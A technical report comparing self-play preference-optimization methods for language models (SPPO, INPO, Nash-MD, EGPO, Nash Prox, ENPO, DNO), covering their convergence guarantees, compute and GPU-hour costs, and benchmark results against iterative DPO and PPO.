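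With win rates, however, one response gains exactly what the other loses in each comparison. The average win rate is therefore always one half when every response in a group is compared with every other. Subtracting this average is the same as subtracting a constant, so GRPO still favors responses that beat the current policy. The same is true of ArenaRL's evenly spaced rewards, which also average one half in every group.

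When a developer adds the win rate to an ordinary score, such as a length penalty, GRPO with K responses gives the win rate K/(K − 1) times its intended weight relative to the score. The weight is 14% too high with eight responses and double what was intended with two. The developer can correct this by multiplying the win rate by (K − 1)/K.

Gao and colleagues also show that updates based on win rates generally don't follow the gradient of any fixed objective. When preferences are cyclic, the policy can therefore keep moving around the cycle of responses, even if every comparison is exact.

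## What do fresh samples and repeated rounds add?

Methods built on the preference game have been proven to approach the Nash equilibrium after enough rounds of training. This can take thousands of rounds, but SPPO and INPO stop after three. In SPPO's published results, more than half of the improvement came in the first round, when the policy was still learning from responses written by the starting model.

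### How many rounds the theory requires

SPPO's guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all T rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that the largest advantage any rival policy can have over this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving that advantage takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that every round finds the exact minimum of its loss and that the developer chooses a smaller step size η for a longer run.

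The size of the error also depends on how far the rival is from the starting policy. The standard bound for the multiplicative-weights update is

rival's win rate against the average policy ≤ ½ + √(D/(2T))

where D is the KL divergence of the rival from the starting policy. Consider a rival that always gives one particular response, which the starting policy writes about once in 22,000 tries. Its D is 10. After three rounds, the formula limits its win rate to 179%, which rules out nothing. The limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and 55% after 2,000. Real training may do much better than this worst case, but the proof can't explain why three rounds work.

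### Why the last policy may not converge

Developers normally deploy the last policy, not the average, and SPPO's exact update can move the last policy away from the equilibrium. In the 70% cycle among A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. Suppose the policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. One exact update with η = 5 changes these frequencies to 49%, 19% and 32%, which raises the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy from 0.057 to 0.072.

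Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it. In this game, every update adds log Z − η/2 to the divergence, an amount that is positive whenever win rates differ. The policy therefore circles the equilibrium on a widening path, while the average of all the policies approaches it. If one response beats every other, small steps avoid the problem, because each update makes that response more common.

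A developer could serve the average by keeping all T policies and picking one at random for each response. Generation would take no more computation than with a single policy, but the developer would have to keep every policy available. At two bytes per parameter, three 7B policies take 42 GB and 2,000 take 28 TB. Calculating a response's probability under the average also requires a pass through every policy. Zhou, Fazel and Du (*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, 2025) reject averaging for these reasons and look for methods whose last policy converges.

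Averaging the models' parameters uses fewer resources, because it needs just one extra copy. The result only approximates an average of the policies, since a model's outputs don't change in proportion to its parameters. Munos and colleagues tried it on a text-summarization task, using a moving average of past parameters as the opponent. The two averaged models they tested won 46% and 49% of comparisons with an ordinary self-play policy, so averaging brought no visible gain.

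### Guarantees for the last policy

Adding the KL penalty to the game can make the last policy converge, because the pull towards the reference policy counteracts the drift. Zhou, Fazel and Du's method, EGPO, achieves this by taking a trial step before each update. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proposes Nash Prox, which solves a series of easier games. Magnetic Preference Optimization (2024) belongs to the same family as Nash Prox. The table gives the main guarantees, and the rates for the first five methods come from Zhou and colleagues.

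| Method | Policy that converges | Error after T updates | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average | 1/√T | None |
| INPO | Last | 1/T | A second frozen model in training |
| Nash-MD | Last | 1/T | A second model for every token of the opponent's response |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Last | 1/(1 + ηβ)^T | A sequence of inner games |
| EGPO | Last | (1 − ηβ)^T | A trial step before each update |
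| Nash Prox | Last | 1/(1 + η/2)^T, counting inner games | Several updates per inner game |

The rates aren't directly comparable because SPPO's applies to the game without a KL penalty, the others apply to the game with one, and η has a different meaning in Nash Prox. INPO's rate also depends on the policy always staying close to the reference, and Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has verified that it does.

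### Nash-MD: an opponent made of two models

Nash-MD is the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, in which the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference. They prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most

8 / (β²(T + 1))

With β = 0.1, the limit falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds. A penalty one tenth as strong would require a hundred times as many rounds, so the guarantee is weakest when the developer wants the policy to move furthest from the reference.

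The opponent is a *geometric mixture*, which multiplies the two models' probabilities after raising each to a power. To sample from it, the program runs both models on the text so far, takes a weighted average of their log-probabilities, and draws the next token from the result. Picking one of the models at random, which works for an ordinary average, would not work here. Munos and colleagues point out that mixing token by token differs slightly from mixing the probabilities of whole responses, because the program rescales the probabilities at every token.

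Generating the opponent's response takes 4WL of compute instead of 2WL. If the policy and the opponent each generate one response, total generation compute rises by half, from 4WL to 6WL. Since generation takes most of the time in online training, a step could take up to about 50% longer.

In practice, the slowdown seems to be much larger than the operation count suggests. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model experiments because the available programs were too slow, at an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. For Nash-MD, the main bottleneck was sampling from the mixture. Fast generation software usually runs one model at a time, which probably explains the extra slowdown.

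Munos and colleagues tested the mixture in a summarization experiment. With a reference share of 12.5%, the trained policy beat one trained by plain self-play in 59% of comparisons. With shares of 25% and 37.5%, it won 50% and 55%. A policy trained only against the frozen reference lost to the self-play policy in 79% of comparisons. Updating the opponent therefore made a large difference, while mixing in some of the reference had a smaller, less consistent effect. They did not tune the settings closely, and they describe the experiment as an illustration of the method.

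### EGPO: a trial step before each update

EGPO first makes INPO's update as a trial, which gives a policy π′. It then returns to where it started and updates again, this time using win rates against π′:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1 − ηβ) · μ(y | x)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y ≻ π′ | x))

The trial step accounts for how the opponent is about to change. In the cyclic example, with η = 5 and no penalty, an ordinary update raised the divergence from 0.057 to 0.072. EGPO instead lowers it to 0.045, with frequencies of 45% for A, 21% for B and 34% for C. But the second step requires responses from the trial policy and new comparisons with them, so each update takes about twice as much work.

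EGPO's error shrinks by a constant factor with every update, which is eventually faster than 1/T. But the proof limits the step size η to 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With β = 0.1, the error bound halves about every 49 updates for three responses and about every 14,000 for 1,000 responses. A language model can write far more than 1,000 different responses to a prompt, so this rate is little help in estimating how long real training would take.

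More updates also can't remove the effect of noisy win rates. The guarantee leaves an error of up to 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β, where σ measures the noise. If every win rate comes from a single verdict, this bound is about 22 in the three-response example, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 220 verdicts per win rate. Past a certain point, adding comparisons within each update helps more than adding updates.

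Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the reference policy in about 77% of comparisons, versus 73% for Nash-MD's best two and 72–73% for plain self-play. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat plain self-play 56–58% of the time. The researchers used the same preference model for training, checkpoint selection and evaluation, so the results don't show whether other judges would agree.

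Zhou and colleagues trained each method for the same number of passes through the data, but not with the same compute. They acknowledge that EGPO effectively uses two iterations for each update, and their results don't show whether plain self-play would catch up if it had twice as many samples. In their simulations, plain self-play did about as well as EGPO when the KL penalty was strong.

In theory, EGPO draws its training pairs uniformly from all possible responses, but nearly all of these would be gibberish. When running it on a language model, Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current policy at temperature 2, choosing among the ten most likely tokens at each step. The slowness that Tiapkin and colleagues found arose partly because the program repeatedly moved the optimizer in and out of memory. Better software could reduce that delay, but it wouldn't remove the second set of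 comparisons, which is part of the algorithm.

### Nash Prox: a sequence of easier games

Games with a strong KL penalty are easier to solve, but their equilibrium stays close to the reference policy. *Proximal-point* methods get around this by adding a temporary penalty for leaving the most recent solution. If πₖ is that solution, each player in the next game maximizes

win rate − β KL(π ‖ μ) − (β/η) KL(π ‖ πₖ)

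The solution becomes πₖ₊₁, and the process repeats. The added penalty stabilizes each game, while the original penalty still determines which policy the sequence converges to. A smaller η makes each game easier to solve but moves the policy less toward the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, a value that Tiapkin and colleagues used in a small artificial game, the bound on the divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by about 5% per game, so reducing it tenfold takes about 47 games. Each game takes several training updates.

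Other proximal-point methods are designed to reach the equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. COMAL (2024) solves a penalized game around a reference policy, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. Zhou and colleagues note that Magnetic Preference Optimization also eventually reaches the equilibrium of the unpenalized game, but that its guarantee puts no limit on how long this takes.

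Nash Prox replaces the separate games with one continuous run. It keeps a *target* model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters, and penalizes the policy for moving away from it. For a 7B policy, the target model takes 14 GB more memory. Processing a pair with it takes 4WL, which raises DPO's 16WL to 20WL. Nash Prox needs no extra responses or comparisons. Unlike Nash-MD and EGPO, it also adds no computation to the slow generation step, because the target model only processes finished responses.

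Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model this way, using a 2B model to make the comparisons. A 27B judge preferred Nash Prox to Online IPO, a form of plain self-play, in 56% of comparisons, and to DPO with fresh samples in 53%. Online IPO won only 47% of its comparisons with DPO with fresh samples, so the target model turned a small loss into a small win.

The number of comparisons may be a bigger obstacle than the number of updates. In the most general setting that Tiapkin and colleagues analyse, where the policy must handle many prompts, guaranteeing an error of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error would take sixteen times as many. Under stronger assumptions the number is proportional to 1/ε², and halving the error would take four times as many.

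### Three rounds in practice

SPPO uses a different third of its roughly 60,000 prompts in each of its three rounds, so the total number of responses and comparisons is the same as in a single round over all the prompts. With the extra rounds, updated versions of the policy generate the later responses, and switching between generation and training adds some time.

Wu and colleagues ran SPPO on two models in 2024. The table shows how many points each round added to the length-controlled win rate.

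| Round | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.69 | 8.81 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 3.62 |
| Total | 11.43 | 15.85 |

The first round accounts for 67% of Mistral's gain and 56% of Llama's. Its responses came from the starting model, so a developer could have generated and judged all of them before training began. Rounds two and three each took about the same compute but added only 1.6 to 3.6 points. Mistral's later gains are each close to the benchmark's sampling error of about 1.6 points, but they total 3.7 points. Llama gained about as much in the third round as in the second, so its results don't suggest that three rounds was the limit.

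The later rounds also brought new prompts, so these figures don't isolate the value of fresh samples. If the starting model had written responses to all 60,000 prompts and SPPO had trained on them in one round, the policy would probably have improved by more than 7.69 or 8.81 points. The difference between that result and the three-round total would show how much the fresh samples contributed.

Longer training can also make a policy worse. Wu and colleagues report that iterative DPO and iterative IPO tended to decline on other benchmarks as they optimized for PairRM's preferences, while SPPO kept improving. Zhou and colleagues trained six methods for ten passes through the data, and only one method had its tenth-pass checkpoint among its two best. EGPO's two best checkpoints came from the fifth and eighth passes. Each additional round gives the policy another chance to exploit the errors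 of a fixed preference model.

### How often to refresh the samples

Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as *semi-online* because the policy generates all of a round's responses at the start and then trains on them for many updates. PPO and Online IPO are *fully online* because they sample new responses for each batch. With 60,000 prompts in batches of 64, a fully online method would refresh its samples about 940 times, while SPPO generates them three times.

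Refreshing more often doesn't require more responses, but it usually takes longer. A fully online method can't generate a whole round in large, efficient batches, and it has to send new parameters to the generating processors after every update.

Refreshing samples frequently brings training closer to the theory in one way. The proofs for SPPO and INPO assume that each round minimizes its loss exactly, but in practice each round stops after a limited number of updates. Zhou and colleagues argue that the resulting errors accumulate from round to round. They rewrite EGPO and Nash-MD so that each full update is a single gradient step on fresh samples, with no inner minimization to approximate.

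As evidence, they report that their version of Nash-MD beat Munos and colleagues' version in 70–71% of comparisons. This result doesn't measure the benefit of fresher samples, because Munos and colleagues' version also takes a single gradient step before sampling again, and the two programs differ in their loss functions and code.

Two other results suggest that the policy needs reasonably recent responses but not perfectly fresh ones. In the summarization experiment, training against a permanently frozen opponent produced a much weaker policy than training against the current one. Huang and colleagues' adjustments kept ordinary reinforcement learning stable with responses up to 128 updates old. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore reasonably start by generating responses in a few large rounds and use the time saved for more prompts.

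### Finding responses that the policy rarely writes

A policy can learn only from the responses that turn up in its samples, however often it refreshes them. In the penalized game, the equilibrium π* satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β)

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium can raise one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of up to e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The equilibrium may depend on a response that the starting policy produces once in tens of thousands of samples, and eight samples per prompt would almost certainly miss it.

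*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this for INPO. It constructs a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β. With β = 0.01, the paper's formula implies that INPO could draw 9 billion samples and still have at least a 50% chance of remaining a fixed distance from the equilibrium.

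This is a worst case, and their experiments show that ordinary training can need far fewer samples. They ran INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.0025, for which the formula gives more than 10⁴² samples. Three rounds of 20,000 prompts each raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 28.6% to 45.8%. A model that has already learned to follow instructions writes good responses often enough for them to appear in the training samples.

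Their solution, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy, the *explorer*, to write responses where the existing comparisons give the least information about what the main policy should do. ENPO also adds a term to the main policy's loss to keep that policy close to its recent responses. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential growth without training a separate preference model. But the version in the proof judges all its earlier responses again against a growing set of opponents. Under its sampling schedule, 100 rounds would take about 26 million comparisons.

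The practical version, Direct ENPO (DENPO), trains the explorer with a short DPO-style run and uses far fewer comparisons. The table shows the results after three rounds, averaged over three training runs. XPO is an exploratory version of DPO.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Win rate, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Win rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6% | 34.8% |
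| XPO | 16 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| INPO | 8 | 45.8% | 53.7% |
| INPO, η eight times as large | 8 | 26.8% | 30.2% |
| DENPO | 6 | 44.3% | 52.0% |
| DENPO, η eight times as large | 6 | 47.9% | 58.3% |

At INPO's default step size, DENPO scored slightly lower than INPO. DENPO's advantage came at larger step sizes, where INPO scored below the starting model. Larger steps could let a policy make more progress in the same number of rounds. However, DENPO adds both the explorer and the stabilizing term, and the stabilizing term alone might explain why it tolerates large steps. The preference labels also came from a scalar reward model, so the experiment did not test exploration with cyclic preferences.

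DENPO generates a quarter fewer responses than INPO, but it trains two models. With an 8B reward model and one training pair per prompt, INPO needs about 46WL of compute per prompt in its later rounds, while DENPO needs about 60WL, 30% more. DENPO could still finish sooner if generation takes most of the time. Nan and colleagues report that DENPO outperforms the other methods at matched computational cost.

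## What does a whole training run cost?

For an 8-billion-parameter policy that generates five responses to each prompt, the amount of computation self-play takes depends mainly on which model compares the responses. With a small preference model, self-play takes about 30% as much computation as PPO. With one the size of the policy, it takes about as much as PPO, and with a 70B judge, it takes about ten times as much as PPO.

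Real runs can avoid most pairwise comparisons by scoring several responses at once. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and ran it for three rounds. The run took 35–45 hours on four A100s and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, which scored six responses per call.

### The cost per prompt

Suppose prompts have 200 tokens and responses have 500. A model then processes 700 tokens to read, generate or train on one response, and a preference model processes 1,200 to compare two. By the formula from earlier, an 8B model needs 16 billion operations for each token it reads or generates and 48 billion for each token it trains on.

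Self-play and iterative DPO train on only the best and worst of the five responses, while PPO and GRPO train on all five. Wu and colleagues limited SPPO to two responses to compare it fairly with iterative DPO. The table gives the number of operations in each step, in units of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion).

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes five responses | 5 × 700 × 16 billion | 0.56 |
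| Policy trains on two responses | 2 × 700 × 48 billion | 0.67 |
| Reference policy reads two responses | 2 × 700 × 16 billion | 0.22 |
| 8B model reads five responses | 5 × 700 × 16 billion | 0.56 |
| 8B model trains on five responses | 5 × 700 × 48 billion | 1.68 |
| 0.4B preference model compares all pairs | 20 × 1,200 × 0.8 billion | 0.19 |
| 8B preference model compares all pairs | 20 × 1,200 × 16 billion | 3.84 |
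| 70B judge compares all pairs | 20 × 2,000 × 140 billion | 56.00 |

Comparing all pairs in both orders takes 20 judge calls. Each call processes 2,000 tokens, including 300 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens of reasoning that the judge writes.

The next table adds up the steps for each method. The training column includes the reference policy and, for PPO, the value model. Some totals differ from the sum of their parts in the last digit because of rounding.

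| Method | Writing | Judging | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Self-play, 0.4B preference model, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| Iterative DPO, 8B scalar reward model | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 2.02 |
| Self-play, 8B preference model, one anchor | 0.56 | 1.54 | 0.90 | 2.99 |
| GRPO, 8B scalar reward model | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play, 8B preference model, all pairs | 0.56 | 3.84 | 0.90 | 5.30 |
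| PPO, 8B reward and value models | 0.56 | 0.56 | 4.48 | 5.60 |
| Self-play, 70B judge, one ranking query | 0.56 | 4.90 | 0.90 | 6.36 |
| Self-play, 70B judge, all pairs | 0.56 | 56.00 | 0.90 | 57.46 |

Using one anchor takes eight calls instead of 20. For the single ranking query, the judge again writes 500 tokens of reasoning.

With a 0.4B reward model instead of an 8B one, iterative DPO would cost 1.48, slightly less than self-play with the 0.4B preference model.

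PPO's total is high because it trains two models on all five responses. Training accounts for 4.48 of that total. Running the reference policy and the value model on the responses takes 0.56 each, and training the policy and the value model takes 1.68 each. These figures assume one training pass. With four, PPO's total would rise to 15.7. If self-play with the 0.4B preference model also trained on all five responses, its total would be 2.99, still a little less than GRPO's.

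Splitting the prompts among several rounds doesn't change these totals. Self-play and DPO can make several training passes over the same pairs, and each extra pass adds 0.67 if the developer has stored the reference log-probabilities.

### When comparisons become the largest cost

The next table shows how the totals change with K. Training on one pair costs the same for any K.

| Method | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
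|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 0.4B preference model, all pairs | 1.14 | 1.65 | 2.33 | 4.99 |
| Iterative DPO, 8B scalar reward model | 1.34 | 2.02 | 2.69 | 4.48 |
| Self-play, 8B preference model, one anchor | 1.50 | 2.99 | 4.48 | 8.45 |
| Self-play, 8B preference model, all pairs | 1.50 | 5.30 | 12.54 | 48.77 |
| PPO | 2.24 | 5.60 | 8.96 | 17.92 |

With the 0.4B preference model, comparisons become the largest use of compute at K = 13, where they take 1.50, writing takes 1.46 and training takes 0.90. At the same K, self-play starts to use more compute than iterative DPO with an 8B reward model. With the 8B preference model, comparisons are the largest use from K = 3, and self-play starts to use more compute than PPO at K = 6. With the 70B judge, comparisons are already the largest use at K = 2.

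Judging each pair in only one order would move these points to K = 25 for the 0.4B model and K = 4 for the 8B model. For the 70B judge, comparisons would still be the largest item at K = 2.

Using one anchor reduces the total much more when K is high. With 16 responses and the 8B preference model, the total falls from 48.77 to 8.45, which is less than half of PPO's total.

### What the operation count leaves out

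The totals assume that every call reads its whole input from the beginning. If a server stored and reused intermediate results, the policy would process the prompt only once for all five responses, reducing the compute for writing them from 0.56 to 0.43. The 8B preference model would process 12,700 tokens for its comparisons instead of 24,000. The total for self-play would fall from 5.30 to 3.36, the same as GRPO's total without caching.

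PairRM can't reuse its results for a response in this way because it builds on DeBERTa-V3, in which each token can attend to later tokens.

The count also excludes training the reward or preference model. If a developer trained one on 60,000 pairs of the same length and then used it for 60,000 prompts, one training pass would add 0.67 per prompt for an 8B scalar reward model and 0.58 for an 8B preference model, which reads the prompt once per pair instead of twice. A 0.4B preference model would add 0.03. The totals would then be 6.27 for PPO and 2.69 for iterative DPO. Many developers download a trained model instead, as Wu and colleagues did with PairRM.

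Offline DPO also relies on existing pairs. Generating two responses per prompt with an 8B model would add 0.22 to DPO's compute of 0.90, excluding labelling.

The most important omission is the slowness of writing compared with reading. The measured DNO run gives some idea of how much this matters.

### How Direct Nash Optimization works

Rosset and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024). In theory, DNO looks at two responses y and y′ and calculates how much their win rates against the current policy differ. It turns the difference into a target probability

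q = σ(P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ | x))

The policy's own prediction depends on how far training has moved the two responses' log-probabilities:

h = β log[π(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x)/πₜ(y′ | x)]

Training then minimizes −q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h), which brings σ(h) as close as possible to q.

If the target q were 1, this would be the ordinary DPO loss with the previous round's policy as the reference, and training would require only a label for which response is better. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 and q is at most 0.73. *Direct Nash Optimization* raises q by multiplying both the win rates and β by the same constant, which leaves the ideal policy unchanged. With a constant of 10, a win-rate difference of 0.5 gives a target of 0.993, but a difference of 0.1 gives only 0.73. The practical version therefore trains only on pairs with a large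 difference in quality.

Tsai and colleagues' version goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4o writes one answer to every prompt, called the *gold response*.
2. The current policy writes five responses.
3. GPT-4o reads all six answers in one query and gives each a score from 0 to 6, with a point for each of six criteria such as relevance and correctness.
4. Every answer with a score of at least 5 can be a winner. It forms a pair with each answer that scored at least two points lower. One point is enough when the policy's answer beats GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to score its own answers highly.
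5. Some pairs from earlier rounds join the new ones. They number up to 30% of the previous round's training pairs and up to 15% of those from the round before that.
6. The policy trains on these pairs once with the DPO loss.

The published algorithm ranks answers by their pairwise win rates, which takes 15 comparisons for six answers, or 30 if each pair is judged in both orders. The experiments in *Direct Nash Optimization* instead used a single scoring query to GPT-4-Turbo, and Tsai and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o.

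This removes the quadratic scaling, but the scores are only a proxy for win rates and can't show a cycle. Tsai and colleagues also point out that a large gap in scores needn't mean a large gap in win rates, and that GPT-4o was always given its own answer last, so position bias could consistently favour or harm it.

### What the DNO run cost

Tsai and colleagues ran their experiments between July and December 2024, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They divided 63,967 prompts among three rounds and report these times:

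| Stage | Hours per round | Hours for three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes responses | 3–4 | 9–12 |
| GPT-4o scores them | about 2 | about 6 |
| Policy trains | 6–8 | 18–24 |
| Total | 11–14 | 33–42 |

The recorded start-to-finish time was slightly longer, at 35–45 hours. Reserving four A100s for that long uses 140–180 GPU-hours, of which generating responses and training account for 108–144. The GPUs were mostly idle while GPT-4o scored the responses. Scoring would have taken five or six hours per round if the program hadn't sent many requests at once.

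About half of the 126,000 GPT-4o calls generated the gold responses, and the rest scored the answers. Comparing all pairs in both orders would have taken 1.9 million scoring calls instead of about 64,000. At the same rate of calls, scoring would have taken 60 hours per round. Pairwise calls are shorter, so they might run faster, but in the worked example the 30 calls would still contain about 11 times as much input text as the single query, even excluding the instructions.

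The largest run in the original DNO experiments used 600,000 prompts, with a GPT-4-Turbo answer for each. One scoring query per prompt would bring the total to about 1.2 million calls.

A single query per prompt can still require a lot of computation, though an API user pays fees instead of supplying the GPU-hours. Tsai and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. With the lengths from the worked example, it would use 4.48 units per prompt to read the prompt and six answers, eight times as much as the policy uses to write its five responses. The scorer writes only the scores, without any reasoning, so most of its computation is for reading, which processors do efficiently.

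The score gap required for a pair largely determines the amount of training. In a separate set of runs, Tsai and colleagues found 148,764 pairs with a minimum gap of one point, 55,402 with two and 1,815 with five. The number of responses per prompt also matters. In another set of runs, one response gave 6,733 pairs, five gave 68,524 and seven gave only slightly more, 68,819.

The times above are for a single three-round run, so they probably exclude learning-rate tuning. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates in the first round of each experiment and kept the better one. Training the first round a second time would take another 24–32 GPU-hours.

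### Checking the arithmetic

Unlike the worked example, the DNO run trained on several pairs per prompt and used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters. The backward pass doesn't have to work out how the frozen parameters should change, so training takes about four operations per parameter and token instead of six. Including the reference policy, a pair takes 0.67 instead of 0.90.

Based on the published counts, the Llama run selected about 49,000 new pairs in the first round, 38,000 in the second and 21,000 in the third. Adding as many old pairs as the rules allow gives 45,000 to 53,000 pairs per round, or about 2.3 per prompt overall. With that average and the lengths in the worked example, the formula predicts that training takes 2.8 times as many operations as writing. Training took about twice as long as writing, though the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.7.

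The formula's ratio is therefore roughly right here, although it was far off for PPO and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. On the same assumptions, generating responses used about 7–9% of this capacity and training used about 9–12%. DNO generates all of a round's responses together, which is relatively efficient. Training was relatively inefficient, probably in part because each processor handled only two pairs at a time.

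The match is approximate because Tsai and colleagues give one set of times without saying which model they timed. The Mistral run selected more pairs, about 3.0 per prompt including old ones.

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) provides a cleaner test, timing DPO and SimPO on the same Llama-3-8B model with four A100s. SimPO has no reference policy, so the formula gives 12WL per pair for SimPO and 16WL for DPO, a ratio of 1.33. DPO took 4 hours and 20 minutes and SimPO took 3 hours and 11 minutes, a ratio of 1.36. The formula works well when both methods only read and train.

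The DNO times also allow a rough estimate of the worked example's GPU-hours. The table assumes 60,000 prompts, with five responses and one training pair per prompt, and uses the middle of the measured ranges for generation and training. It also assumes that models use 40% of an A100's capacity when they only read text, and that the judge uses 8% when it generates text.

| Method | Writing | Judging | Training | Total GPU-hours |
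|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 0.4B preference model, all pairs | 39 | 3 | 34 | 76 |
| Iterative DPO, 8B scalar reward model | 39 | 7 | 34 | 81 |
| Self-play, 8B preference model, one anchor | 39 | 21 | 34 | 94 |
| Self-play, 8B preference model, all pairs | 39 | 51 | 34 | 125 |
| Self-play, 70B judge, all pairs | 39 | 1,500 | 34 | 1,570 |

Self-play with the 8B preference model takes 2.6 times as many operations as iterative DPO but only about 1.5 times as many GPU-hours, because the extra operations all go into reading text rather than generating it. The 70B judge is still by far the most expensive option, and about 60% of its time goes into generating its reasoning. At $2 per GPU-hour, the runs would cost from about $150 with the 0.4B preference model to about $3,100 with the 70B judge.

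The table omits PPO because these writing speeds depend on generating a whole round at once, which PPO can't do.

### Other published training times

More recent papers mostly report offline DPO and its variants. The table includes the DNO run for comparison.

| Run | Model | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Llama-3-8B | 4 A100s, 4.3 hours | 17 |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B | 4 A100s, 3.2 hours | 13 |
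| DNO, three rounds | Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B | 4 A100s, 35–45 hours | 140–180 |
| Offline DPO | Qwen3.5-27B | 8 A100s, 152 hours | 1,218 |

The DNO run used about eight to eleven times as many GPU-hours as offline DPO on a model of the same size. Generating fresh samples accounts for only part of the gap, because DNO's training alone took 72–96 GPU-hours, on more than twice as many pairs as it had prompts. If the offline run used about 60,000 pairs, as is common, it took about 1.0 GPU-second per pair, compared with roughly 1.8 to 2.4 for DNO. More efficient training software might therefore have saved more time than removing the generation stage.

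Newer, faster GPUs reduce these figures. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Mistral-7B with two variants of DPO on two B200s. The text reports about 2.3 hours per pass, but a table lists 1.5 hours for one variant, so a pass took between 3 and 5 GPU-hours.

Response length can matter as much as the choice of hardware. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cut the maximum length from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, which left 87% of the responses complete and made training nine times faster. Each DPO run then took five hours on six B200s, or 30 GPU-hours. The same change would presumably also help self-play, since a preference model has to read every response several times.

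*Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026), the source of the 27B result, also reports about 2,870 GPU-hours for SCoRe, a reinforcement-learning method that teaches models to correct their own answers. This is 2.4 times as many as DPO took on the same model. The 27B DPO run took about 70 times as many GPU-hours as the Llama-3-8B run, but the model has only about 3.4 times as many parameters, so most of the difference must come from the data, text length and training setup. The 27B DPO run also needed 146 GPU-hours of pilot experiments, more than the estimated total for self-play with an 8B preference model in the worked example.

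## Does self-play give better results for the same compute?

In the most closely matched tests, self-play methods beat iterative DPO on chat benchmarks with about the same compute. Most of the gain seems to come from a different training loss, which adds very little compute. A smaller part seems to come from pairwise comparisons, which add more. The evidence is weak because most scores come from single runs, and changing the learning rate can affect a score as much as changing the method.

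Most of these experiments date from 2024 and used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ArenaRL experiments are from 2026 but also used an 8B model. None of the experiments included PPO, so ArenaRL's comparison with GRPO is the closest they come to testing against standard reinforcement learning.

### Changing only the loss

Wu and colleagues used SPPO and iterative DPO to train the same 7B Mistral model on the same prompts. For both methods, they sampled responses as SPPO usually does and used PairRM to pick the winner and the loser. They chose each method's settings by PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. Only the loss differs, so the two runs need almost the same compute. The researchers also ran iterative IPO (identity preference optimization), which trains the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities towards a fixed number.

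The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The starting model scored 17.11% with answers of 1,676 characters on average.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Answer length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |
| Iterative DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |
| Iterative DPO, run by Snorkel | – | – | 26.39% | 2,736 |

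After three rounds, SPPO leads DPO by 6.2 points. The lead shrinks to 4.3 points against DPO's best checkpoint, from round 2, which is the one a developer would keep. That 4.3-point lead is about twice the sampling error of a difference between two such scores. In round 1, when both methods trained on responses from the same starting model, SPPO led by only 1.0 point. Most of the gap therefore opened because DPO stopped improving.

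The last row suggests that DPO can score higher than it did in Wu and colleagues' run. Snorkel, an AI company, had already published a model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, and Wu and colleagues copied its base model, prompt split and use of PairRM. Snorkel's model scored 4.1 points higher than their DPO run and 2.1 points lower than SPPO, so the gap between the two DPO runs is larger than the gap between SPPO and the better DPO run.

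Results were similar on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, SPPO scored 23.3% and Snorkel's model 20.7%, a difference within sampling error. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, SPPO scored 7.59, Snorkel's model 7.58, and Wu and colleagues' DPO run 7.09.

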